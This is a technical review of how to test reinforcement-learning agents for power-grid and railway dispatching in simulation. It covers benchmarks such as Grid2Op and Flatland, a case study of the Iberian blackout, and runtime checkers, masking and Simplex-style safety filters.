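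Operators can learn little from average survival about what they have to guard against, so Lehna and colleagues collected the agents' failures. They ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios of the 2022 environment, ten times each. The first agent did nothing. The second used a learned policy to switch substations once a line reached 95% of its limit. The third used the same policy but also looked for a better overall layout as soon as a line reached 85%. The agents failed in 99%, 70% and 69% of their 16,620 runs, respectively.

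The researchers compared the grid one step before each failure with its state at the start, and used an algorithm to sort the roughly 40,000 failures into groups. Most of the passive agent's failures (56%) fell into a group with heavy overloads, where on average the busiest line was at 143% of its limit and about four lines were already out. Only 12% of the learned agents' failures fell into that group. About 60% fell into another, where on average 5.5 substations were no longer in their original layout. The busiest line in that group was at only 103% of its limit and fewer than one line was out, so staff who watched only line loadings would have had little warning.

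This fits the idea that learned agents prevent ordinary overloads but gradually switch the grid into a fragile state. It doesn't prove it, because the groups describe what the grid looked like, not why it failed. A tenth of the passive agent's failures were also in the "changed topology" group, although that agent never switched anything. Still, the pattern gives an operator a good reason to limit how many substations an agent may have split at once. Lehna and colleagues draw another conclusion, that topology agents need redispatch as well.

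The analysis also revealed a flaw in the environment. When the opponent disconnected one particular line, a cascade always followed in fewer than three steps, because the agents could neither reduce the demand behind that line nor supply it by another route. This attack caused 4,057 failures, a tenth of the total. An operator should look for such cases before comparing agents, since they make every score depend partly on luck, and should check whether its real grid has a similar weakness.

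Lehna and colleagues then trained models to predict failures from the state of the grid. The best model distinguished coming failures from survival with 87% accuracy. It was less accurate when predicting further ahead, and 25 minutes before a failure it classified 38% of cases as survival. In the earlier handover example, staff needed 30 minutes in all, so even 25 minutes' notice would be too late.

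False alarms could be a bigger problem. Half the states in the test data came before a failure, but on a real grid almost none do. Suppose one state in 1,000 precedes a failure and the model is right 87% of the time about both kinds of state. In 1,000 states it would raise about 130 false alarms and at most one true one, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

### Voltage agents on New England's grid model

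*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of voltage-control agents on a model of a real grid. The team includes staff of ISO New England, which operates the high-voltage grid in that part of the United States. They began with a 14-bus test case and an artificial 200-bus model of Illinois. (A bus is an electrical node, and a substation can contain several.) They then moved to ISO New England's own model, which has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers.

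In each test, the agent starts from a snapshot of the grid in which some voltages lie outside 95–105% of their nominal value. It changes the control settings, the software recalculates the power flow, and this repeats until all voltages are back in range or the agent runs out of attempts.

The agents still worked on the large model. On the New England grid, an agent was trained on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. It was then tested 5,000 times with ten outages not used in its training, and it corrected the voltage at the first attempt every time.

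The researchers found weaknesses only in tests on the two smaller grid models. They trained agents on grids with wrong line impedances, in the worst case with random errors of up to 20% on every line, and tested them on the correct grid. The agents still brought the voltage back into range, but energy losses rose. An agent limited to 625 combinations of generator settings learned more slowly and adapted less well than one that could choose any value. Agents also used far more equipment than necessary. One changed the settings of at least 16 of the 17 adjustable transformers in 98% of cases, until the researchers added a reward for leaving transformers alone. Even with the strongest version of that reward, three agents trained in the same way differed considerably in how many transformers they adjusted, so an operator has to test the particular policy it will install.

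The tests by Shi and colleagues are too limited to support their conclusion that the agents have proved suitable for managing real grids. The researchers first merged buses joined only by breakers, leaving about 1,200 buses, so they never tested the agent on the breaker-level detail that makes the original model realistic. They also did not repeat the impedance-error tests on this model. They selected only thirty outages for a grid with 3,400 branches. In some cases, the outage itself removed the voltage problem before the agent acted, so the agent had nothing to correct. The study also does not compare the agent with ISO New England's current method of controlling voltage.

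The task was also easier than topology control because an agent that corrects a single snapshot of the grid sees the result immediately and does not have to handle the effects of its decision over the following hours. The study is good evidence that grid size alone need not prevent a voltage agent from working, but it does not show whether the agent would keep a grid secure as conditions change through the day.

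### Judging a simulator

An operator can go through the following points before it accepts simulated results as evidence. The last column describes the Grid2Op benchmarks.

| Point to check | What the operator needs | What the benchmarks offer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid size | Its own grid, often with hundreds or thousands of buses | 14 to 118 substations |
| Breaker-level detail | The real busbars and the connections each one allows | Two busbars everywhere, with any element on either |
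| AC limits | Limits on voltage and reactive power as well as line flows | AC calculation, but only overloads, unserved demand and separated areas count |
| Voltage and stability | Behaviour of generators and inverters from second to second | Nothing between five-minute steps |
| Protection | Actual relay settings for lines and generators | Lines disconnect after a fixed number of overloaded steps |
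| Forecast error | Errors as large as in its own forecasts | Artificial time series |
| Neighbouring grids | Flows from grids whose operators make their own decisions | A closed grid, in which all agents share one reward |
| Switching delays | Time for each breaker operation, and the chance that it fails | The action takes effect within its step |

Both benchmarks' developers acknowledge most of these gaps. They built the benchmarks to compare learning methods, and a closed grid with artificial data is reasonable for that purpose. A method that cannot keep 36 simulated substations running is unlikely to work on a real grid. But a method that scores well could still fail there if its score depends on something the simulator permits and the real grid does not.

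The gaps that matter depend on what the agent is allowed to do. The congestion agent described earlier needs an exact breaker layout for the six substations where it may switch, but a coarser one may be enough elsewhere. Since staff approve each of its actions, the simulation also has to include the minutes that approval takes. The agent has to cope with wrong forecasts and with flows that change when a neighbour switches something. For a voltage agent, the rows on voltage and protection matter most.

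The operator can check the simulator against past switching actions and can also use it to replay a recorded disturbance. To do this, the operator loads the state of the grid from shortly before the disturbance, enters the same switching and faults, and compares the calculated flows and voltages with the measurements.

### Could the benchmarks have produced the Iberian blackout?

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a hard case for this checklist because the collapse had little to do with overloaded lines. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reconstructs it second by second. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in the province of Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later all AC lines to France and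 Morocco had disconnected. According to Power Magazine, the direct-current link to France disconnected last, at 12:33:24. The sequence took 27 seconds, less than a tenth of one Grid2Op step.

Many of the generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose, which disconnected more generators. Automatic load shedding, which had helped to restore the frequency in 2006, could not stop a cascade of this kind.

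ENTSO-E lists several conditions that let the voltage climb so far. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid (Portugal allowed 420 kV), which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) at 100 MW absorbs only 10 Mvar when its output halves, even if the voltage is already too high. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

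Staff could have connected more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Switching was manual, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

The Grid2Op benchmarks could not have produced this cascade, which began when generators disconnected because the voltage at their terminals was too high. The benchmarks' AC calculation works out voltages, but their rules disconnect only lines, and only for overloads, faults or maintenance. The topology and redispatch agents also have no reactors to switch. A simulation with five-minute steps might have calculated one state at 12:30 and the next at 12:35, with the blackout between them.

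An agent's reward could even have risen while the grid moved towards collapse. In the redispatch task of MARL2Grid-TR, the reward is 1 minus the average line loading, so it rises as lines carry less power. But a lightly loaded high-voltage line pushes the voltage up, and ENTSO-E names lower line loading as one of the causes of the blackout.

The New England study comes closer, because its agents control voltage. Under their reward, any voltage above 105% of nominal is a violation, which is 420 kV on a 400 kV grid. An agent trained with this reward would have tried to lower the voltage while it was still within Spain's normal limits. But the tests use steady snapshots, which assume that the grid doesn't change while the agent adjusts its settings, and they don't simulate generators disconnecting one after another.

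More detailed software would also need the right data. ENTSO-E found that the protection settings of many generators departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. A simulator that assumed the required settings would have kept those generators connected. The American research institute EPRI reports that fast voltage changes on the 400 kV grid also caused overvoltages at 220 kV, where protection disconnected the substations that collect power from renewable plants. Units below 1 MW, such as household solar panels, disconnected too, and ENTSO-E's panel had to estimate how many. An operator should ask plant owners for their actual settings and, where it cannot get them, run the tests with several plausible values.

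A grid operator should also test an agent's slow decisions separately from what happens in the seconds after a fault. In Spain, the voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. In that time, a voltage agent would decide how many reactors to keep connected and when to ask a power station to absorb more reactive power. An AC simulator with five-minute steps can test those decisions if it includes the reactors and the voltage limits. The operator can then load the resulting grid states into a simulator that models generators and their protection from second to second, and disconnect one large plant. If other plants disconnect as a result, the agent has left too little margin, even if every voltage was within its limit before the fault.

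## Testing railway dispatching agents in simulation

Because the interlocking prevents conflicting routes, simulated tests of a dispatching agent mainly need to measure whether trains reach their destinations, how late they are and whether they block each other. Most published tests use Flatland, an open-source simulator that the Swiss railway SBB created to attract research on dispatching. Deutsche Bahn has built a much more detailed simulator and tested agents on the real track layout around Magdeburg.

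### How Flatland works

The train rescheduling problem is to find new routes, orders and times for trains affected by a breakdown or delay. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) classes it as NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent (2020) explain in *Flatland-RL* that SBB used a simplified grid instead of a full physical simulation so that researchers could run experiments faster.

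Each square cell of the grid contains a piece of track, such as a curve or a switch, and holds at most one train. At every time step, each train receives one of five commands: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or do nothing. Trains cannot reverse, so if two meet head-on on a single track, they block it for the rest of the episode. Trains also break down at random. The software receives the length of each breakdown as soon as it starts, information that real dispatchers rarely have.

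The third version, Flatland 3, added different train speeds and gave each train an earliest departure time and a time by which it should arrive. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the score as 1 − Σ*D*/(*mT*), where *D* is the number of steps by which each train is late, *m* is the number of trains and *T* is the maximum length of the episode. A train that never arrives is assigned an arrival time equal to the end of the episode plus the time it would still need to reach its destination.

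On the smallest map, an episode has seven trains and lasts up to 508 steps. Suppose five trains arrive on time and one arrives 40 steps late. The last was due at step 200 and is still 30 steps from its destination when the episode ends at step 508, so its delay is 508 + 30 − 200 = 338 steps. The total delay is 378 steps, and the score is 1 − 378/(7 × 508), or 0.89. This score looks good even though one train in seven never arrived, so an infrastructure manager should ask for arrivals and deadlocks to be reported separately.

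### Planning against learning, 2019 to 2021

SBB first held a Flatland competition in 2019, and most entrants used planning methods. The 2020 organisers added a separate ranking to encourage reinforcement learning. Entrants had eight hours to solve as many increasingly difficult problems as they could. The best planning program solved 362 and scored 297.5, while the best learned entry solved 336 and scored 214.2. The planning program had passed the learned entry's final score after 15 minutes.

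The same team, An_Old_Driver, won again with Flatland 3 in 2021. Its program plans the trains in order of priority, finding each one the quickest path that avoids the trains already planned. For Flatland 3, the team gave priority to trains with little slack, which is the time between a train's earliest departure and its due arrival, minus the journey time. The program then repeatedly deletes the paths of a few trains, plans them again and keeps the result if total delay falls. After a breakdown, the other trains keep to their planned order on every shared cell, even if they have to wait, which prevents deadlocks.

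The 2021 competition had 150 problems with 7 to 425 trains, each problem worth at most one point. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues developed a better learned agent after the competition, and the table shows selected results from their paper, *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2023).

| Entry | Method | Score | Trains that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 141.0 | 88.0% |
| Zain | Planning | 132.5 | 88.8% |
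| Jiang and colleagues, later | Learning | 125.3 | 66.4% |
| SmartTrains | Planning | 118.0 | 76.9% |
| WaveTeam, best learned entry in 2021 | Learning | 27.9 | 38.6% |

Entrants could move up a level only if at least a quarter of their trains arrived. WaveTeam's score suggests that it got through only 30 to 40 of the 150 problems, so fewer than half of its trains arrived even though it probably faced only the easier problems.

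Jiang and colleagues improved on this by letting each train's agent examine more than ten levels of branching track, where earlier agents usually examined about three. Its score was comparable to those of the second- and third-placed planning methods, as they report, but it brought far fewer trains to their destinations than the second-placed program did. With 425 trains, only 39% arrived, yet the agent scored 0.72 per problem.

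It was also slow. If the average times that Jiang and colleagues report are for single problems, solving all 150 would take about 21 hours, but the competition allowed two. An_Old_Driver spent only about 5% of its two hours on planning, because the simulator used the rest. Different computers account for some of the difference, but these results don't support the idea that learned agents are faster than planners.

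### Newer agents

A speaker at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2025) claimed that multi-agent reinforcement learning was catching up. The strongest recent evidence comes from Castagna and colleagues, whose agents control both departures and routes. The agents learned mostly by imitating a search program, which tried out many continuations of each simulated situation. They learned to copy the program's choices for trains that reached their destinations.

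Castagna and colleagues ran 50 episodes at each of five levels, with 7 to 80 trains and breakdowns lasting 20 to 50 steps. They gave all trains the same speed, which makes the task harder because more trains run at once. With 80 trains, about 64 were active at the peak, compared with 46 when speeds differed.

A planning method brought the most trains to their destinations when there were seven or ten trains. The learned agents did best with 80, nearly doubling the number of arrivals, but only about half of their trains arrived. No more than four trains per episode, on average, ended in deadlock. Many never departed because the agents held them back until too little time remained.

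The researchers then replaced each part of the system with a simple rule. Without the learned departure policy, the system did as well with up to ten trains, but in dense traffic it deadlocked about as often as an agent that always took the shortest route. Much of the benefit in dense traffic therefore comes from keeping trains out of a full network. A planner can do this too. An_Old_Driver's 2020 program planned only some of the trains at the start and added the rest later, partly to avoid congestion.

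The planner in this comparison may also have been an incomplete version of the winning program, by the team An_Old_Driver. Castagna and colleagues say that team's software replans without deadlocks, but it did deadlock in their tests, and they describe only its first step, planning trains in order of priority. They also say that the planner and Jiang's agent did worse than in the original papers because both had been designed for mixed speeds. Jiang and colleagues report that 63% of trains arrived in tests with 80 trains on a map of the same size, but those trains ran at mixed speeds, so the figure cannot be compared with Castagna's. Before concluding that learning has overtaken planning, an infrastructure manager should ask for a test against the complete winning program, at the speeds its own trains run.

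In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling* (Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart, 2026), agents also start by copying a planner, then practise in a learned model of how the railway responds. On difficult problems, they did up to 23% better than MAMBA, a learning method that doesn't copy a planner. Bourgeat and colleagues argue that planners cannot be deployed directly, partly because they need information about the whole network. But a traffic management system already collects that information, so an infrastructure manager could run the planner directly.

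Some agents choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020) warns that such agents may be unsuitable for the Flatland simulator. An agent that chooses correctly 99 times out of 100 can still send one train head-on towards another, and neither can back out. If a supplier's agent works this way, the infrastructure manager has to run each scenario many times or require the agent always to take its top-ranked action.

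A new competition for both learning and conventional optimisation may provide a fairer comparison. Egli announced the "Real-World Baselines Challenge", part of the AI4REALNET project, in *Flatland-rl* in May 2026. The project has also added new scenarios and performance indicators to Flatland, according to CORDIS.

### Deutsche Bahn's tests around Magdeburg

SBB, Deutsche Bahn and the French national railway, SNCF, organised Flatland 3, but Deutsche Bahn has also developed its own simulator through Digitale Schiene Deutschland. It adapted the simulator for training agents in a project with the AI company InstaDeep from November 2020 to December 2021. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence as a game changer for Capacity and Traffic Management* (2022) reports that the project's agents could plan at least 300 trains on more than 3,000 km of track "within a very short time".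 It gives no comparison with another method, and many experiments used artificial networks.

The later studies are smaller but use a real network. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes combining reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation. *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Roets and colleagues, 2024) makes each train an agent that sets its own speed and the switches ahead of it.

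| | Learning with optimisation | Multi-agent, one station | Multi-agent, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Around Magdeburg's central station | One busy station | 29 stations, 343 km of track |
| Traffic | 20 to 35 trains in two hours | 10 trains | 17 to 41 trains, mixed freight and passenger |
| Disturbance | A section of line suddenly closed | None | None, or a busy central track closed |
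| Scenarios | 7 | 100 | 72, each with and without the closure |
| Compared with | Conventional optimisation | Trains at full speed on random routes | Trains at full speed on random routes |
| Computing time | 10 to 20 seconds | Not reported | Under 30 seconds |
| Result | Better in six of seven | 100% of train runs completed, against 69% | 94% with and without the closure, against 14–16% |

The combined method is more relevant to an infrastructure manager because it tries to minimise total delay and is compared with a method that a railway might actually use. But seven scenarios are very few. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win at least six out of seven about 6% of the time. Digitale Schiene Deutschland calls the improvement significant but does not give its size in this account. The result also depends on how long the optimiser was allowed to run. An exact optimiser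 that runs to completion finds the lowest delay its model permits, so another method can beat it only if the optimiser stops early or uses a simpler model.

The multi-agent study used a much weaker baseline, which runs every train as fast as possible, chooses routes at random and never holds one train for another, so most of its trains end up stuck. Beating this baseline shows that the agents have learned to coordinate, which is hard on a network with 619 junctions, but not that they dispatch as well as people or conventional software.

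The agents also received a point for each stop they reached and another for the destination, with earlier points worth more. They received no reward for keeping to the timetable, and the success rate does not measure punctuality. A rate of 94% is also too low, because with 30 trains, about two would fail to complete their runs within a schedule averaging 42 minutes.

The agents' handling of the closure is more encouraging. They rerouted the affected trains and moved others out of their way, although Schneider and colleagues had trained them with various closures but not this one. Training took 72 hours on a computing cluster and covered about eight years of simulated time, but an infrastructure manager would complete it before putting the agents into service.

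Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) reports the same 100% and 94% success rates, maximum of 41 trains and computing time, so it is not an independent confirmation. It adds that conventional methods already need more than an hour for 35 trains, while the agents' computing time grows only in proportion to the number of trains.

### Do conventional methods really take too long?

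Practical software rarely optimises every decision for every train at once, which can take too long. *A rolling-horizon framework for integrated freight train rescheduling and track assignment* describes a conventional optimiser that plans part of the network for a limited period, commits to only some of the decisions and plans the rest again as new information arrives. In tests with Dutch data on 423 trains and 60 stations, it produced workable schedules within practical computing limits. Its model of the railway is coarser than Deutsche Bahn's, so this result does not disprove the claim about 35 trains. It does show that an infrastructure manager should compare a learned agent with software that divides up the problem, not with an optimiser that attempts everything at once.

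Learning can also speed up an optimiser without replacing it. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) deals with disruptions in a station area, where a blocked track or faulty switch forces trains onto other routes and platforms. The software learns from solved cases which of the timetable's routes will probably stay in use. It fixes those routes, which leaves the optimiser far fewer options to search. If no valid plan remains, the software releases some of the fixed routes. It then releases a few more in case they allow a better plan.

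Within three minutes, this method found a better plan than the unrestricted optimiser in 56.7% of cases based on real disruptions, and in 77.4% of the hard ones. Most wrong predictions did little harm, but mistakes about a small group of routes often left the optimiser without a valid plan. Overall prediction accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well the method worked.

This arrangement suits a cautious infrastructure manager because the optimiser enforces the rules on routes, platforms and train spacing even when a prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction may still lead to a worse plan or lengthen the computation. The tests also cover only one station area at a time, so they do not show how a decision there affects trains an hour down the line.

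### What a dispatching simulator must contain

The table compares the competition version of Flatland with the simulator and tests that Schneider and colleagues describe.

| Item | Flatland | Deutsche Bahn's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and acceleration | Trains start and stop instantly | Train physics, simulated second by second |
| Signalling logic | One train per cell | Interchangeable modules for different safety systems |
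| Platform length | Every train fits in one cell | Exact stopping positions, but no described check of train length |
| Connections | None | Not in the reward or results |
| Crew and rolling stock | Always available | Different train types, no crew |
| Closures | Only where a train has broken down | Closed tracks and faulty switches |
| Uncertain dwell times | No intermediate stops | Intermediate stops, but no reported test of varying dwell times |
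| Neighbouring dispatchers | None | Trains enter and leave at fixed points, with no dispatcher beyond them |

Leaving braking out of a simulation can reverse a dispatching decision. In the junction example from the first section, letting the regional train go first causes 14 minutes of total delay. If the fast train is six and a half minutes late, holding the regional train for it causes only 13. But if the regional train has to stop at the junction and loses two more minutes braking and accelerating, holding it causes 15. An agent trained in Flatland would not learn to account for those two minutes.

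On a real railway, the signalling system reserves the track ahead of each train, often over a long distance, so a second train may have to wait even though the next stretch of track is empty. If a simulator lets trains follow each other more closely than real signalling allows, it will overstate how many trains the agent can get through a junction.

Other omissions produce plans that staff cannot carry out. An agent without data on platform lengths may send a 400-metre train to a 200-metre platform. If it ignores crew schedules, it may hold a train until the driver has no permitted working time left, or cancel one whose driver was due to take over another train. Delay figures also understate how much missed connections matter to passengers. A train that departs three minutes sooner to stay punctual may leave 80 connecting passengers on the platform for an hour.

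Some agents need only part of what the table lists. The dispatching agent described earlier reorders trains at eight junctions, so its simulator must model running times and signalling there accurately. It must also model dwell times at the stations in between, because a train that spends two extra minutes at a platform may reach the junction after the train it was supposed to precede. For an agent that chooses platforms, the simulator must also include platform lengths and passengers' connections.

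### Replaying disrupted days

The infrastructure manager can use records of past days to test what the simulators leave out. As on a grid, it first has to check the simulator without the agent, by replaying a recorded disruption with the dispatchers' own decisions. The simulated trains should pass each junction at close to the recorded times. In the junction example, a difference of two minutes was enough to make the wrong order look right, so an average error of two minutes there would be too large.

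The next step is to replay the same day with the agent making the decisions. The agent must receive news only when the control room received it. Suppose staff heard at 08:10 that a line would reopen at 09:00, but it stayed closed until 09:40. The agent has to plan for 09:00 until the correction arrives. An agent trained in Flatland, where it always knows how long a breakdown will last, may do badly when estimates are wrong. The infrastructure manager can measure how much delay the wrong estimate adds by replaying the day again with the true reopening time and comparing the delays.

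Once the agent decides differently from the dispatchers, parts of the recording no longer apply. If a train reaches a station ten minutes later than it did on the recorded day, more passengers may be waiting and boarding will take longer. The infrastructure manager should therefore replay each day many times, with dwell times drawn from records of similarly late trains at that station. A plan that beats the dispatchers' only when every stop goes to schedule is too fragile to use.

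Neighbouring areas are harder to simulate because the recording shows only how their dispatchers responded to the original plan. Experienced dispatchers can control these areas during a test. A cheaper option is to have the simulated neighbour refuse a train for ten minutes at awkward moments and see whether the agent can hold the train somewhere without blocking others.

If the simulator does not include crews and connections, staff can check them afterwards by comparing each of the agent's plans with that day's driver rosters and connecting trains, then counting how many they would have had to reject. They should do the same for the dispatchers' own decisions, since people also miss connections and run out of drivers.

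An infrastructure manager can use DISPLIB, a 2025 train dispatching competition, for a first comparison between suppliers. The competition has published its problems, the entrants' solutions and a program for checking them. These solutions are a stronger baseline for a learned method than trains on random routes. But each problem requires a single plan, so it cannot show how an agent responds as disruptions develop during the day.

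The choice of days also affects the result. The infrastructure manager should choose the days itself, keep them from the supplier until the test, and include days when the dispatchers did well. If it replays only the worst days in its records, the dispatchers will have made mistakes on many of them, and the agent will look better than it is.

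## Checking each action before it is carried out

None of the agents in these simulations did well enough to justify sending its commands straight to the equipment. The separate N-1 check described earlier can form the core of a checker, a program between the two that puts every proposal through the same steps:

1. It confirms that the data are fresh, by comparing the measurements' time stamps with the clock and the flows in the network model with the measured ones.
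2. It confirms that the operating envelope permits the action.
3. It simulates the result, including each intermediate state if the action takes several breaker operations.
4. It removes each element on the contingency list from the simulated grid in turn and recalculates flows and voltages.
5. It compares all these results with the limits.
6. It carries out the action, substitutes one that it has already found safe, or hands over to a person.

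If staff approve each action, the checker should run before they see the proposal and again just before the command is sent, because the grid may change while they read. On a railway, a simulation of train movements replaces the middle steps, and the main problem to look for is deadlock.

*EPIGRIDS* (2026), which describes seven synthetic models of transmission grids, reports that up to 22 contingencies per model failed to solve. The checker should count these as failures, because the lack of a solution may mean that the grid would collapse. In the same models, between 0.5% and 4.2% of contingencies caused a new overload. If a real grid is in that condition, a checker that requires full N-1 security will reject every action, including helpful ones. A more workable rule is to accept an action only if it creates no new violation and worsens no existing one, and to alert staff to any remaining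 violations.

Besides limits on line loading and voltage, NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* lists short-circuit currents, whether generators stay connected and synchronised, and stability in the seconds after a loss. NESO interviewed six software vendors and nine transmission system operators and found no topology tool that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically and at scale. An operator would probably have to build its checker from several programs.

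### Three parallel lines

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 180 MW between two substations. Each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the grid is N-1 secure. An agent now proposes to open one of the lines to relieve another part of the grid. In simulation, each remaining line carries 90 MW, which is within its rating. But when the checker also simulates the loss of one of those two lines, the last line carries all 180 MW, 80% above its rating, so the checker should reject the proposal.

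With two lines in service, the connection is N-1 secure only up to 100 MW. If the connection carried 95 MW, the same action would pass, but rising demand could make it unsafe an hour later. The checker therefore has to test the action against the forecast for the whole period the line will stay open.

Rejecting the proposal works here because leaving all three lines closed is safe. If a storm has already disconnected one of them, doing nothing leaves the grid one failure away from a severe overload, and opening another line makes things worse. The only safe option is to cut the flow from 180 to 100 MW by redispatch. An agent that can only switch lines cannot do this, so the checker must hand the decision to staff.

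A rule that needs less computation would miss the problem. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) restricts agents to arrangements in which every busbar has either no lines or at least two, so that losing one line cannot cut off a busbar. But opening one of the three parallel lines can satisfy this rule and still leave the last line to carry 180 MW if another fails.

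### Two trains and two full loops

A single-track line connects West station with East station. The line has two passing loops, P near West and Q near East, each with two tracks. In each loop, a freight train waiting for a driver occupies one track. A passenger train at West is due to go east, and another at East is due to go west. Both stations have spare tracks.

Suppose a single-track line has two-track passing loops at P and, further east, at Q, and a freight train without a driver is parked in each loop. The agent requests a route for an eastbound train to P. The line and the second track at P are free, so the interlocking accepts. The agent then requests a route for a westbound train to Q, and the interlocking accepts that too. Both loops are now full, and each train occupies the track the other needs. Every route was safe when the interlocking accepted it, but neither train can continue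 until staff reverse one of them or find a driver for one of the freight trains.

The second request caused the deadlock. If the agent had kept the westbound train at East, the eastbound train could have run through Q to East and left the line clear. To catch the mistake, a checker has to look beyond the next piece of track and search for an order of movements that gets every train to its destination. Such an order still existed after the first request but not after the second.

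This search is trivial with two trains but may not be on a large network. *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (2021) notes that guaranteeing freedom from deadlock is NP-hard, like train rescheduling itself. It suggests using deadlock detection as a run-time check on dispatching software that uses approximate methods. Such software would include a learned agent.

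If the search runs out of time, the infrastructure manager could apply a stricter rule that lets a train leave only if the checker can reserve a free path to a place where every opposing train can pass it. This rule would have kept the westbound train at East, but it would also delay some trains that could have left safely.

### Masking, filters and proof

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a barrier needs to guarantee safety. A safety function *φ*(*s*, *a*) equals 1 if the barrier can verify that action *a* is safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The barrier may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. An action is safe only if every state it can lead to is within limits and allows at least one further safe action. A system that starts in such a state can therefore always take another safe action and stay within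 limits.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, both during training and afterwards. A run-time filter lets the agent propose any action, then corrects unsafe ones. It can substitute a safe action, perhaps from a backup controller, or project the unsafe action onto the closest safe one. The closest safe action is clearly defined for a power station's output, but often not for switches. Formal verification proves mathematically, before a controller is used, that it has a certain property in every situation within a defined range.

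| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent never selects an action outside the mask | The mask stays on in operation and is correct for the current state |
| Run-time filter | No action that fails the check reaches the equipment | An accurate model, fresh data, enough computing time and a safe fallback |
| Formal verification | The proved property holds throughout the range of the proof | The mathematical model covers the real system, and nobody has changed the software since |

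Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection in simulations of a pendulum and a small aircraft. All three methods kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average. The safety guarantee rests on assumptions that both systems satisfy, including that a safe action always exists. After a storm, a grid may have no safe switching action, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

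A mask can also remove too many actions. In tests that van der Sar and colleagues describe, an agent limited to 5% of the available actions survived half the time steps when no opponent attacked the lines. When an opponent did attack, the small set helped because its actions were more robust.

Large neural networks are difficult to verify, so engineers can instead prove properties of the safeguards around a learned agent. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from an unproven high-performance controller to a simple safe one when the system nears an unsafe state. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this to a learned controller on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid. They derived the switching conditions from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that proves the backup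 controller will keep the system out of unsafe states. The microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a safety proof for the backup controller. This matters to grid operators because their natural backup is a redispatch program or a person, and either would be hard to prove safe.

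Both designs have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reports that filters introduce chattering (rapid back-and-forth corrections) and that Simplex gives the main controller only as much freedom as the proof for the backup allows. Chattering would wear out circuit breakers, so a grid checker also needs to limit how often each one operates.

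### What filters have achieved on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a filter in Grid2Op. At each step, the agent can disconnect one line or do nothing. The filter simulates the next step and blocks any disconnection that would push a line above 98% of its limit, so the agent does nothing instead.

When Malik forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid, an agent without the filter survived 50 of 200 steps on average, and one with it survived 158. The busiest line in the filtered runs still reached 114% of its limit on average. The filter could block actions that would make matters worse, but doing nothing was probably not safe either. A two-level agent behind the same kind of filter survived all 200 steps. The busiest line peaked at 85% of its limit, and the filter blocked only one action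 every four episodes.

Every version survived to the end on the large grid, including one without a filter, so that test cannot show what the filter contributed. The test was also short, since an episode of 200 steps lasts less than 17 hours. Because the filter does not test contingencies, it would have let the agent open one of the three parallel lines.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) comes closer to what an operator needs. Its agent ranks 2,030 topology actions, and an added check simulates the ten best with and without the loss of each line. The agent then chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every episode scores 80, the check changed the average score from 43.84 to 44.43. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the check did not measurably reduce performance. However,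 if all ten actions failed the contingency test, the agent chose the action with the lowest loading without any outage. An operator would want it to hand over control instead, but the study does not test that stricter rule.

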